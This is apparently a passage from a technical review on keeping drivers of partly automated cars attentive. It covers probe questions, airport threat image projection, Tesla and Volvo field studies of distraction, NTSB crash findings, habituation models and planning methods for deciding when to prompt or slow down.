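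She proposes several comparisons, including a simulator study that randomises what a prompt asks and when it appears. Researchers should also record when the system withheld a prompt and what rule it followed. Otherwise prompts might appear to help only because the system issued them in easier situations or to more responsive drivers.

Researchers should also measure the driver's understanding separately from the reply to the prompt, and check whether it predicts how well the driver takes control. The car game had no separate measure, so its results cannot distinguish a player who was already alert from one who became alert because of the previous question.

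Feng also wants models tested on new prompting policies as well as new drivers. A model trained on a car that asks one question a minute might fail in a car that holds conversations, even with the same driver. Finally, she proposes comparing a system that plans its questions and driving jointly with one that plans them separately, giving both the same sensors and time. This would show whether joint planning reduces needless interruptions and mistaken judgements that a driver is ready.

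### Planted threats in airport screening

Airport security uses probes to which the examiner knows the right answer. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that the threat was not real. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). It is meant to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training.

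Because the software plants the threat itself, a screener who doesn't report it has definitely missed it. A driver's slow answer is harder to interpret because it has many possible explanations. The detection rate, which is the share of planted threats that a screener finds, means little without the number of false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would find every planted threat.

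A screener's detection rate for planted threats is an average over a long period. If a screener finds 16 of 20 in a month, the rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 58 to 92 percent. That may be precise enough to identify someone who needs training, but it cannot show whether the screener was attentive at a particular moment.

The planted images may also be too easy to detect. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some look unrealistic because of visual artifacts or implausible combinations of threat and bag. A screener could learn to spot the artifacts, and the detection rate would then overstate their ability to find a real bomb.

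### Why rare targets are easy to miss

Screeners need such help partly because real threats are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original laboratory study by Wolfe and others, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

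Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute the effect mainly to the same caution seen in many vigilance experiments, not to a loss of sensitivity. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that searchers look at fewer objects in each image and declare it clear sooner.

Feedback can make searchers more likely to miss rare targets. If they learn after every image whether they were right, they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and Wolfe on spotting road hazards, in which participants missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received such feedback.

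*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of images with frequent targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets would work as well if they were scattered through the task, as they are in airport screening. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. A tenth of the ordinary images contained a T. For about half of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra images containing a T among the 250 ordinary images in one block of trials, and gave feedback after each extra image. The other students instead received a single burst of 50 images, half of which contained a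 T.

Both methods improved detection in the ordinary images, which came without feedback, and neither produced a detectable increase in false alarms. Students also took about 0.23 seconds longer to decide that there was no T. Later experiments suggested that feedback was not the main reason for the benefit. The planted images made targets seem more common, and in the scattered version they raised the share of images with a target from 10 to 25 percent.

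Planting threats therefore changes the attention it is meant to measure, much as questioning a driver does. The detection rate describes screeners who have come to expect threats at the planted rate, and they might miss more if the planting stopped. An airport can accept this as long as it keeps planting images, because it wants good detection more than a pure measurement. But it matters to anyone who uses the rate to predict how people, including those who review the work of AI systems, would perform without planted items.

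When students searched for both a T and an O, the benefit of planted targets was also mostly limited to whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes resembling that letter but did not inspect more items in total. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of breast cancer screening, found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

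If the same holds on the road, a car would have to ask its driver about pedestrians, or objects that look much like them, to get the driver to notice pedestrians. Even that might not be enough, because the evidence comes from people who were already searching a screen, whereas a driver watching a film would first have to look up.

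## Using prompts to raise attention, and how the effect fades

Researchers have tried to raise attention by redirecting the eyes with alerts, asking questions about the scene, using conversation to counter drowsiness, and temporarily handing part of the task back to the person. The right prompt depends on why attention has dropped, since a driver absorbed in a film needs to look up, while a drowsy one may already be facing the road. Most experiments have measured the benefit over minutes, although a driver may receive the same prompts for years.

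### Alerts, questions and handing work back

Some of the most detailed data on how alerts shift drivers' gaze come from ordinary driving. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analysed a month of driving by 14 people who had borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and at the time it monitored attention only by detecting whether the driver applied a turning force to the wheel.

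If Autopilot detected no such force for a while, a small icon, a written message and a flashing blue light appeared silently on the central screen. A driver who did not respond usually heard one tone, then two, then a continuous tone as the car slowed down. Autopilot then stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip.

In a study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before a silent reminder, 56 percent during it, and 74 percent in the ten seconds after it. The reminder drew their eyes to the screen that displayed it, and they did not watch the road more afterwards than before. The researchers could not determine where drivers were looking in about a third of these episodes, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

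A question about the scene at least gets people to look in the right place. In the car game, one such question made distracted players 154 ms faster ten seconds later, with no significant gain after 20 seconds. Other questions may work over longer periods. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study by Bier and others in which drivers got trivia questions linked to the driving task. They tired later than a control group, but having a co-driver also delayed fatigue, so the benefit may have come from having something to do or someone to talk to.

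Handing part of an automated task back to people gives them practice at the work they are supposed to monitor. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while watching for failures in an automated engine-status task. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes, while in another group only those who had monitored poorly did so. Both methods improved monitoring.

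That design left about 40 minutes of automated operation in which to observe a benefit, much longer than the interval in the car game. It is harder to use safely on the road, because returning the steering to drivers who monitor poorly would give it to those least ready to take it. A car would have to return a task in which it could still correct the driver's errors by itself.

### Two minutes of conversation

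Cockram and colleagues studied passive fatigue, the loss of alertness that comes from having too little to do. They draw partly on a theory that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little and expands when it demands more. A short conversation might therefore help by adding a small demand.

Forty people each spent almost an hour in a Level 3 prototype on a closed test track. They first watched videos and responded to three takeover requests. The car then drove seven uneventful three-minute laps with the videos off. At the start of the sixth lap, a voice assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4 talked with 25 of the drivers for two minutes, while the other 15 had no conversation. The assistant asked, for example, what the drivers could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife.

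The drivers rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before the drive, at the start of the fifth lap and at the start of the seventh. The overall average rose from 3.15 to 4.29 by the fifth lap. Sleepiness then fell among those who had the conversation, while the control group was sleepier at the final rating than before the drive. The two groups differed reliably only at the final rating (p = 0.028). The difference between their trends was fairly large by convention (partial η² = 0.13, a measure of how much of the variation that difference explains).

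On this scale, 4 means "rather alert" and 5 means "neither alert nor sleepy", so the average driver was only mildly drowsy before the conversation. The study therefore provides less evidence about people struggling to stay awake. In the study's timetable, the final rating came only about a minute after the conversation ended, so Cockram and colleagues do not establish how long the effect lasts.

The study also does not show that conversation improves takeovers. Everyone got a request from the car to take control on the last lap, but the paper does not report how quickly or how well they responded.

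In an earlier simulator study by Mahajan and others, a recorded voice spoke to drivers every three minutes during a half-hour Level 3 drive. Cockram and colleagues cite this study and report that drivers with the voice were 39 percent more likely to complete a takeover successfully. However, Mahajan and others modelled takeover time, so the figure may describe how soon drivers took over rather than how many succeeded.

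In videos from the test track, drivers who talked with the assistant scanned their surroundings more than those who did not. This is hard to interpret, because the assistant had asked them to look around. The researchers did not use eye tracking, and they recorded which behaviours occurred but not how often. Since the control group sat in silence, the study also cannot show whether questions about the scene worked better than a radio programme or a chat with a passenger would have.

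The conversation caused problems for some drivers. One driver reached for the wheel when the voice began, apparently mistaking it for a takeover request. Several who were already alert because they distrusted the car found the assistant distracting. Another driver thought two or three minutes of talk every 20 minutes would be enough. Each person had only one conversation on the track, so the results cannot show whether the assistant would still wake drivers up after repeated use.

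### What Tesla drivers learned in a month

In the Tesla study, the 14 drivers received 3,858 reminders over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, or about one every three miles. Ninety-eight percent of these ended at the silent first stage.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
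| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Times Autopilot locked a driver out | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to avoid the escalation, as escalated reminders as a whole became rarer. Lockouts also fell, but one person accounted for 12 of the month's 16, so that fall is weak evidence about the other drivers.

Drivers' attention to the road, however, declined. Mueller and colleagues examined the period from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. For silent reminders, the share of this time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. When drivers took their hands off again after a reminder, they did so about a second sooner.

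The silent reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter, which suggests that drivers learned to respond faster, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long as before to put one back. Drivers could also end a reminder by turning a dial on the wheel or pressing a stalk, and in 126 cases they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. They could do any of these things without looking at the road.

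IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". This fairly describes what the system rewarded. However, the study had no group without reminders, and drivers without them might have become even less attentive. It also did not measure attention over whole trips, and the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot.

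### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

A second study from the two institutions shows that a hand on the wheel can be a weak sign of attention. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. The car's Pilot Assist, also a Level 2 system, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Two software updates during the study split the drivers into three groups. The first made the automated steering more continuous, and the second added reminders that escalated in colour and sound.

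The table gives the percentage of highway driving time that people spent on distractions involving the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| After the steering update | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| After both updates | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

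The last group had the strongest reminders and was the most distracted. With Pilot Assist on, its members had both hands off the wheel only 1.5 to 2 percent of the time, but they were busy with something other than driving about a third of the time. They followed the hands-on rule almost perfectly without paying the attention to the road that the rule was meant to ensure.

The stronger reminders did not necessarily cause the distraction. The researchers had changed their recruitment to find people who drove more on highways, and the training for this group emphasised the benefits of the automation. The rise over time in the other two groups is also uncertain, because in the last two weeks the ten people in the first group used Pilot Assist on highways for a total of one hour, and the ten in the second for about 36 minutes.

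The IIHS announcement says all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but for the first two groups this was true only in the last two weeks. During the first two weeks, those two groups were less distracted with it on.

### Cameras and short glances

Both studies have since appeared in journals, Mueller and colleagues' in May 2025 and Reagan and colleagues' that September. The cars in them relied on steering sensors, whereas a camera can check the driver's eyes directly. But a camera-based system still needs a rule for when to issue a reminder, and drivers can learn that rule too. When the IIHS (2024) began rating the safeguards in partly automated cars, it warned that many lacked reminders that were early or forceful enough.

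Two fatal crashes involved cars that use a camera to monitor the driver. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio, Texas. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia. According to the NTSB, both Fords were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, which means the driver must still watch the road.

The San Antonio driver received two alerts, each with sound and images, in the 30 seconds before impact. The camera recorded him looking at the central screen during the final five seconds, except for brief glances at the road about 3.6 and 1.6 seconds before impact. He did not brake. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about reminders because that driver was both intoxicated and using a phone, according to NTSB findings reported by CNN (2026).

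In 2026 the NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring system add up short distractions over a long period and warn drivers about the total. It also asked Ford to distinguish looks at the road from looks at a phone held in the same line of sight, and to time alerts to minimize the time drivers spend looking away.

Adding up the time a driver spends looking away could help. Suppose a camera system warns only after five uninterrupted seconds of looking away. A driver who repeatedly looks away for four seconds and then glances at the road for half a second will never get a warning, despite looking away 89 percent of the time. A running total would catch this driver. But the recommendation is not evidence that the resulting alerts would keep people's attention on the road, and drivers might learn to stay under the new limit too.

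### How prompts lose their force

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated prompt. Someone who has heard the same chime hundreds of times may barely notice it, particularly if nothing has ever followed it. False alarms could speed this up by teaching people that the prompt rarely means anything.

Tesla's reminders often gave drivers reason to draw that lesson. In 52 percent of the silent reminders where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. Eight of the nine lockout sequences with usable video also began with a hand on the wheel. These were false alarms about the driver's hands, but the drivers may still have been inattentive.

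A person can also keep responding reliably even as the response stops reflecting attention. This can happen with the vigilance devices in many train cabs, which require the driver to press a pedal or button at intervals. If the driver doesn't press it, the device gives a warning with a light or buzzer, then applies the brakes.

The device works well for detecting a driver who has collapsed. But the required press is always the same, whatever is happening on the track. With enough practice, a driver may do it without thinking, much as people change gear, and perhaps even when drowsy. The device would then record a long series of quick responses from someone who was not watching the line. Asking for a response that depends on the scene, such as the colour of the last signal, would make it harder to respond without paying attention, but would also demand more of the driver.

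The Tesla results look more like this second problem than like habituation. Drivers put a hand back on the wheel as quickly as before, and fewer reminders escalated, whereas habituated drivers should have responded more slowly or ignored more reminders. They had good reason to respond, because they would lose Autopilot for the rest of the trip if they ignored the reminders. A new sound might revive a response weakened by habituation, but it would do little about drivers who know exactly how small a movement will stop a reminder.

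### A prompt that weakens with use

The waking effect in the earlier example was a constant 60 percent, no matter how many questions the driver had already answered. To include habituation, a designer can replace that constant with

w = w₀ × e^(−kh),

where w is the chance that the next prompt brings an inattentive driver's attention back, and w₀ is the chance for a driver with no recent prompts. The quantity h measures recent exposure. Each prompt adds 1 to it, and it then decays, halving every T minutes. The constant k sets how much force a prompt loses for each unit of exposure.

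Suppose that w₀ is 0.6, k is 0.2 and T is 10 minutes, which are invented values. If the system prompts the driver at regular intervals throughout a long drive, h settles into a steady pattern. The last column below assumes the driver is inattentive whenever a prompt arrives.

| Time between prompts | h just before a prompt | Chance that the prompt works | Successful prompts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
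| 20 minutes | 0.3 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| 3 minutes | 4.3 | 0.25 | 5.1 |
| 1 minute | 13.9 | 0.04 | 2.2 |

With these numbers, prompting every minute recovers the driver's attention less than half as often as prompting every three minutes. A model with a constant 60 percent success rate would predict that prompting every minute recovers it three times as often as prompting every three minutes.

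The change makes estimation only slightly harder, because the system records when it issues each prompt and can calculate h exactly. A designer could divide h into four levels and add them to the state, which would turn the 14 states in Pant and colleagues' model into 56. The designer could also represent the extra harm of false alarms by adding more than 1 to h when a prompt reaches someone who was already attentive. The system would have to estimate that amount from its belief, because it cannot determine with certainty whether the person was attentive.

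The observation model must also change if drivers start to acknowledge prompts automatically. In the earlier example without a waking effect, inattentive drivers answered quickly with probability 0.4, and a quick answer raised the belief that the driver was attentive from 0.645 to 0.78. If practice raises that probability to 0.7, a quick answer should raise the belief only to about 0.67. A system that still used 0.4 would overestimate the attention of its most practised drivers.

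The Tesla data cannot supply values for k and T because drivers received reminders when the car detected no force on the wheel, so those who got the most reminders were often those who took their hands off most. A study that randomly assigned people to different intervals between prompts over several weeks would avoid this problem. It could measure attention by how quickly drivers notice a hazard that appears a minute after a prompt. Breaks of different lengths would show how quickly prompts become effective again. Changing the prompt's sound partway through the study would help distinguish habituation from a learned routine.

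Such a study would also need to cover changes in the car. Feng points out that a software update can change what the car does well, while the driver's habits and the car's stored profile of the driver still reflect the old version. Values of k and T measured before an update might therefore not hold after it. They probably also differ between people, judging by the driver who had 12 lockouts in a month.

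## Deciding when to prompt and when to act without the person

Prompts interrupt people and become less effective with repeated use, so a car should not issue one every time it detects possible inattention. A simple rule is to prompt only when the errors this would probably prevent outweigh the harm of interrupting the driver and making later prompts less effective.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

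Suppose the car may soon have to ask the driver a hand-off question. Let p be the probability of that, and C the cost of a wrong answer. The car's belief that the driver is attentive is b, and Δ is how much more often inattentive drivers answer wrongly than attentive ones. Inattention then adds an expected cost of

p × C × (1 − b) × Δ.

If a prompt wakes an inattentive driver with probability q, it removes a share q of this cost. The car should therefore prompt when

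p × C × q × (1 − b) × Δ > cost of the prompt.

With the invented values p = 0.3, C = 100 and Δ = 0.12, and with q = 0.6 and b = 0.645 from the earlier example, the left-hand side is about 0.77. A prompt is therefore worthwhile if the loss it causes is 0.5, but not if it is 1.

Under this rule, if a prompt carries a penalty of 0.5, the car should prompt when the belief b is below 0.77. This threshold depends on the road ahead. If p doubles to 0.6 because the map shows roadworks, the threshold rises to 0.88. If p falls to 0.05, the gain is always below 0.5, so the car should not prompt even if the driver is certainly inattentive.

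p should cover only the time during which the prompt's effect lasts. In the car game, the benefit of a question was detectable after 10 seconds but not after 20. If a car needs help about once every ten minutes and the effect lasts ten seconds, p is about 1/60 and the gain drops from 0.77 to 0.04. By this rule, a prompt at an arbitrary moment in a quiet drive is therefore worth little. It is worth much more if the car can tell that a hand-off is likely.

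The expected improvement in accuracy is q × (1 − b) × Δ, or 2.6 percentage points in this example, which is too small for the car game to have detected. Designers can estimate p from their own cars' records, but they have little evidence for estimating q and Δ.

### What looking one step ahead leaves out

The rule covers only a single hand-off, so it leaves out any benefit to later hand-offs and any harm to later prompts through habituation. It also gives no value to the driver's answer, although it might change what the car does next.

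Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024) dealt with the last of these problems in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*. In their simulations, several robots share one human operator whose skill they don't know. Before each step, every robot calculates how much the operator's help would improve its expected performance and submits that amount as a bid. The operator helps the highest bidder, and the robots use the result to update their shared belief about the operator's skill.

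Each robot looks only a few steps ahead, because the other robots' discoveries would soon make a longer plan out of date. It therefore undervalues a request that would mainly reveal how skilled the operator is, since the benefit comes later or goes to another robot. Costen's team corrects for this with a bonus:

reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × expected fall in the variance of the belief.

With two robots and ten tasks each, values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 gave results about as good as those of a planner that considered both robots together. With lower values the robots learned too little about the operator, and with higher values they neglected their tasks. The joint planner took 10.5 minutes per decision, while the bidding system took two.

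The weight has no natural value, though. In a second set of simulations, on navigation, the researchers set α to 0.99 because the two terms were on very different scales. The operator's skill stayed the same throughout each run. For a driver whose attention changes, this kind of bonus would have the same flaw as a reward for lower entropy, since it rewards certainty rather than attention.

### Learning a policy from the car game

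Pant and colleagues look further ahead by assigning points to each outcome and searching for the policy that earns the most points over time.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer to a hand-off question | 0.95 in the first step, 5 percent less for each further step |
| Wrong answer to a hand-off question | −2 |
| Asking an attention question | −0.01 |
| Correct answer to an attention question | +0.01 |

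The second row depends on a correction to the report. The formula subtracts a constant for each wrong answer. According to the text, this constant must be zero or more, but the list of settings gives it as −2. Subtracting −2 would give the driver two points for every mistake, more than the driver earns for a right answer.

The reported scores suggest that this is only a misprint. If every failure was a wrong answer, a two-point penalty puts the four policies in the simulation in the reported order, and a two-point bonus reverses that order. With the penalty, the learned policy would score about 22 percent higher than asking no attention questions, while the reported difference is 37 percent. If every failure was instead a missing answer, which earns nothing, the difference would be only about 6 percent.

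The other settings put almost no penalty on attention questions. Each question deducts 0.01 points, which a correct answer restores. Even when the points are not restored, the penalty is about a three-hundredth of the difference between a right and a wrong answer to a hand-off question. Pant and colleagues attribute the small number of questions their policy asks to this penalty, but the penalty seems too small to explain that number.

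To find the policy, they first treat the driver's attention as visible. A method called value iteration then calculates how many points the car can expect from each state if it always acts well. It begins with a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces it with

V(s) = max over actions of [immediate reward + 0.99 × expected V of the next state],

until the values stop changing. During the drive, the car cannot see which state the driver is in, so it uses its belief to choose among the actions that these calculations favour. This is much easier than solving the POMDP itself, which would require a good action for every possible belief.

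The shortcut is poorly suited to a system meant to gather information because it calculates values as if the car will know the driver's state at every later step. An action that only reveals the state therefore appears to have no benefit. The car will still update its belief from the driver's answers, but it will ask questions only for their expected effect on attention and points. Planners that work directly with beliefs can also account for the value of the information in an answer.

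### The simulated results

The researchers tested the learned policy on simulated drivers that followed the fitted model with three steps per question. They compared it with three other policies: one that never asked attention questions, one that asked at random with probability 0.5, and one that asked whenever the belief in "inattentive" exceeded the belief in "attentive" by at least 0.1. They ran each policy 100 times, with 100 steps per run.

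| Policy | Correct hand-off answers | Attention questions per hand-off | Steps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 98.2% | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| None | 92.8% | 0 | 1.57 |
| Random | 95.4% | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| Belief threshold | 95.9% | 2.9 | 1.54 |

The learned policy cut failures from 7.2 to 1.8 percent and asked fewer questions than the two other policies that asked questions. With 100 runs each, these differences are too large to be simulation noise.

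However, the belief threshold is a weak baseline. The random policy asked about half the time and averaged 1.48 questions per hand-off, so asking at every opportunity would average at most about 2.96. The threshold policy averaged 2.9, so it must have asked at almost every opportunity. A threshold set with the one-step rule might have done much better.

Asking almost constantly produced more failures than asking selectively, which is also odd, since the model does not include habituation and puts almost no penalty on questions. Perhaps questions in the fitted model sometimes make an attentive driver inattentive. The averages from the car game are weak evidence that questions slowed undistracted players, but Pant and colleagues do not discuss this.

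A more serious problem is that the questions made simulated drivers more accurate but hardly any faster, whereas distracted real players had become faster but not detectably more accurate. Any policy that moves simulated drivers into the model's attentive state will improve their accuracy, whether or not a question would improve a real person's accuracy.

The size of the improvement is also suspicious. Without attention questions, simulated drivers got 92.8 percent right, close to the average for real players with and without arithmetic. With the learned policy, they got 98.2 percent right, more than the 96.6 percent that real players got with no arithmetic to distract them. A few on-screen questions would therefore have to help more than removing the distraction.

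The simulated car also needed help unusually often. The learned policy was based on a 0.3 chance of a hand-off question at each 1.33-second step, or one question every five seconds or less on average. In the game, players got one every 30 seconds. Pant and colleagues tested the policy with chances from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that it lost no more than about 5 percent of the available reward. This suggests that the policy can tolerate errors in the hand-off rate, but a usable car would need to ask for help far less often than even the lowest rate they tried, and the test did not vary the driver.

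The simulation therefore shows that the method can find an efficient policy if the fitted model is right. The team planned another online experiment to test whether the method helps people, in which the learned policy and the policies it was compared with would determine when to ask.

### Slowing down as well as prompting

Besides prompting an inattentive driver, a car can, for example, slow down to give the driver more time to respond. The best choice may be to do both, which makes the driver's answer useful.

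To continue the example, suppose a question carries a penalty of 0.1. Slowing down carries a penalty of 0.6 for lost time and removes all the extra risk from inattention. After a question, the estimated probability that the person is attentive is 0.92 if they answer quickly and 0.67 if they do not.

| Plan | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.28 |
| Ask | 0.61 |
| Slow down | 0.60 |
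| Ask, then slow down only if no quick answer comes | 0.46 |

Asking alone is about as good as slowing down alone. Asking first and then deciding whether to slow down is better than either, because the car slows down only about a quarter of the time, when the driver is more likely to be inattentive. The difference between 0.61 and 0.46 is the value of the information in the driver's answer, which the one-step rule leaves out.

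Calinescu and colleagues plan alerts and speed together in a system called Safe-SCAD. Their example has three levels of attention, two alerts that can be on or off, and two speeds. The controller acts when the driver's attention level changes, and at intervals while the driver is not fully attentive. If the driver is fully attentive, it turns off the alerts and returns to normal speed. Otherwise it chooses a new combination of alerts and speed based on the driver's attention level and the current combination. It can therefore escalate, for example by adding a vibration to a sound that has not worked, and then slowing down.

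There are 16 situations in which the controller must choose, and it has eight options in each, so about 280 trillion controllers are possible. To compare them, the researchers use a continuous-time Markov chain, a model in which changes happen at any moment and at fixed average rates. If an event has a rate of r per second, the chance that it occurs within t seconds is

1 − e^(−rt).

For instance, if a sound restores a driver's attention after five seconds on average, r is 0.2 and the chance that it works within ten seconds is 86 percent. Given all the rates, a program called a model checker calculates three totals that a controller would accumulate over a four-hour drive:

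- nuisance, which depends on which alerts are on;
- progress, which depends on speed;
- risk, which depends on speed and the driver's attention.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far, then searches for Pareto-optimal controllers. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other controller is better on one total without being worse on another. The search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer and produced controllers ranging from cautious and annoying to quick and risky.

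With the points that Pant and colleagues use, someone has to decide in advance how many needless questions are as bad as one error. The method from Calinescu's team lets designers see the available trade-offs before they choose a controller. Someone still has to define nuisance and risk as numbers, but the choice is easier to examine.

The model's main weakness is that it needs data on the average time drivers take to move between levels of attention for every combination of alerts and speed, which could mean estimating 48 separate rates. Calinescu and colleagues found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They suggest combining published studies, experiments and recordings from cars in use, and possibly updating the rates for each driver. The model also doesn't account for earlier alerts, so it assumes the hundredth alert of a long drive has the same effect as the first.

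Because the controller treats DeepTake's classification as correct, there is also no reason to check it with an alert. DeepDECS, a successor that Calinescu developed with others, accounts for the classifier's measured errors when searching for controllers. The researchers tried it in simulation on the same driver-attention problem.

When Calinescu and colleagues described Safe-SCAD in 2021, they had not yet tried the complete system on people and were planning a study in a driving simulator.

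### When the driver does not respond

The UN rule on automated lane keeping, in its original form of June 2020, requires the car to detect every situation in which it needs the driver to take over, including when it is approaching a road it was not designed for. The car must then issue a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take control. It must also issue one if the driver is unavailable and has not responded to the alerts meant to bring their attention back.

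The request has to come early enough for an attentive driver to take over safely or, if nobody does, for the car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which may simply be stopping in the lane. The car may slow down to gain time while it waits. Calinescu and colleagues describe the rule as recommending signals that the driver can see, hear or feel, without specifying how to combine them.

The original rule limited cars to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h under certain conditions. The higher speed makes waiting for an unresponsive driver more demanding, because the car must handle everything on a longer stretch of road by itself. In the 15 seconds that the British proposal would allow for an inattentive driver to recover, a car travels 250 metres at 60 km/h and about 540 metres at 130 km/h.

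UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers assistance systems in which the driver remains responsible. It requires these systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate warnings if not, and stop the car if the driver still does not respond. Stopping safely is harder at Level 2, because the car normally depends on the driver to notice its mistakes and must now stop without that help.

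Stopping is also dangerous, particularly on a motorway where following drivers do not expect it, so Safe-SCAD assigns a risk to the manoeuvre. The car should stop when the expected harm from continuing exceeds the expected harm from stopping. The expected harm from continuing depends on the belief about the driver. In Tempe, a controller that used the camera facing the operator could have shortened or skipped the one-second pause in braking once she looked down.

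Such a controller would need a cautious default for when its estimate of the driver's attention is uncertain. A camera that loses sight of the driver's eyes provides no evidence that the driver is attentive, so the estimate should drift towards its long-run value until better evidence arrives. Whether the car should then brake depends on how dangerous the situation is and how much harm unnecessary braking would do.

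### Choosing between the person and the machine

Stopping is the last resort for a car, but many systems can choose between a human operator and an automatic controller. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) simulates a drone that must take a good photograph at each of four places. The human succeeds 90 percent of the time when alert and 30 percent when tired, and the automatic controller succeeds 60 percent of the time. The system cannot observe whether the human is tired.

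If only the next photograph mattered, the human should take it whenever the belief in "alert" is above one half. Suppose it is 0.7. The human's chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, so the human should work. If the photograph is bad, the new belief is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.25.

The human's chance of success drops to 0.45, and the automatic controller should take over. A good photograph would instead have raised the belief to 0.875.

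The researchers' planner uses the belief directly to plan several steps ahead. Over 2,000 simulated flights at each setting, it used less fuel on average than a planner set up for a human who would tire after a fixed number of tasks. The difference was large when both planners were set up for a human who would last about seven tasks but the human tired much sooner. The planner with a belief detected the bad photographs and stopped giving the human the work.

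In a second test, the system chose which of two players should take each shot in the computer game *Angry Birds*. No people took part in either test, and here the "human" was one of two programs, one much more skilled than the other. Estimating which program was playing helped most when both were about equally likely, and made little difference when one of them nearly always played.

In this approach, the system judges the human by the photographs they take, so it learns nothing new about the human once the automatic controller takes over. This doesn't matter in the simulation, where the operator never recovers from tiredness, but a real operator might be ready again after a ten-minute rest. The system would have to give the person control again to find out.

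That is acceptable when a failure wastes a little fuel, but a car cannot safely test a drowsy driver by handing over control. In related work by Kyle Wray and others on cars that transfer control, the system beeps to learn about the driver. Costen's team mentions this work but avoids such signals because a designer who uses them must model how people respond.

### Controllers that use heart and brain signals

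A system can also measure the body to learn about the person without handing over the task. In 1995 Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA built an early system of this kind. It calculated an index of engagement from EEG, dividing the power of the faster beta waves by that of the slower alpha and theta waves. The system gave the person manual control of a task when the index fell, to engage them again, and returned the task to the automation when the index rose.

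Pope's system reacted to each change in the index. Later controllers use such signals to estimate the person's state, and they plan ahead from that estimate. Singh, Roy and Chanel tested one in *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction* (2022) on 13 people without flying experience, who flew a simulated aircraft while answering requests from a team of drones. Every six seconds, the controller chose whether to hold back some of the requests. It inferred the pilot's workload from their heart rate and heart rate variability, and measured their performance directly.

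The heart signal was weak evidence of workload. The classifier recognised low workload 64 percent of the time and high workload 66 percent. If high and low workload are equally likely beforehand, one "high" reading raises the probability of high workload from 0.5 to only 0.64, but three in a row raise it to about 0.85 if their errors are independent. Workload in the experiment changed only every five minutes, so the controller had time to collect many readings. Attention to the road can change within seconds, which leaves much less time to collect them.

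With the controller on, participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and followed their assigned headings better. Their overall performance score, which also counted their answers to the drones, did not improve significantly, and their heart measurements did not change.

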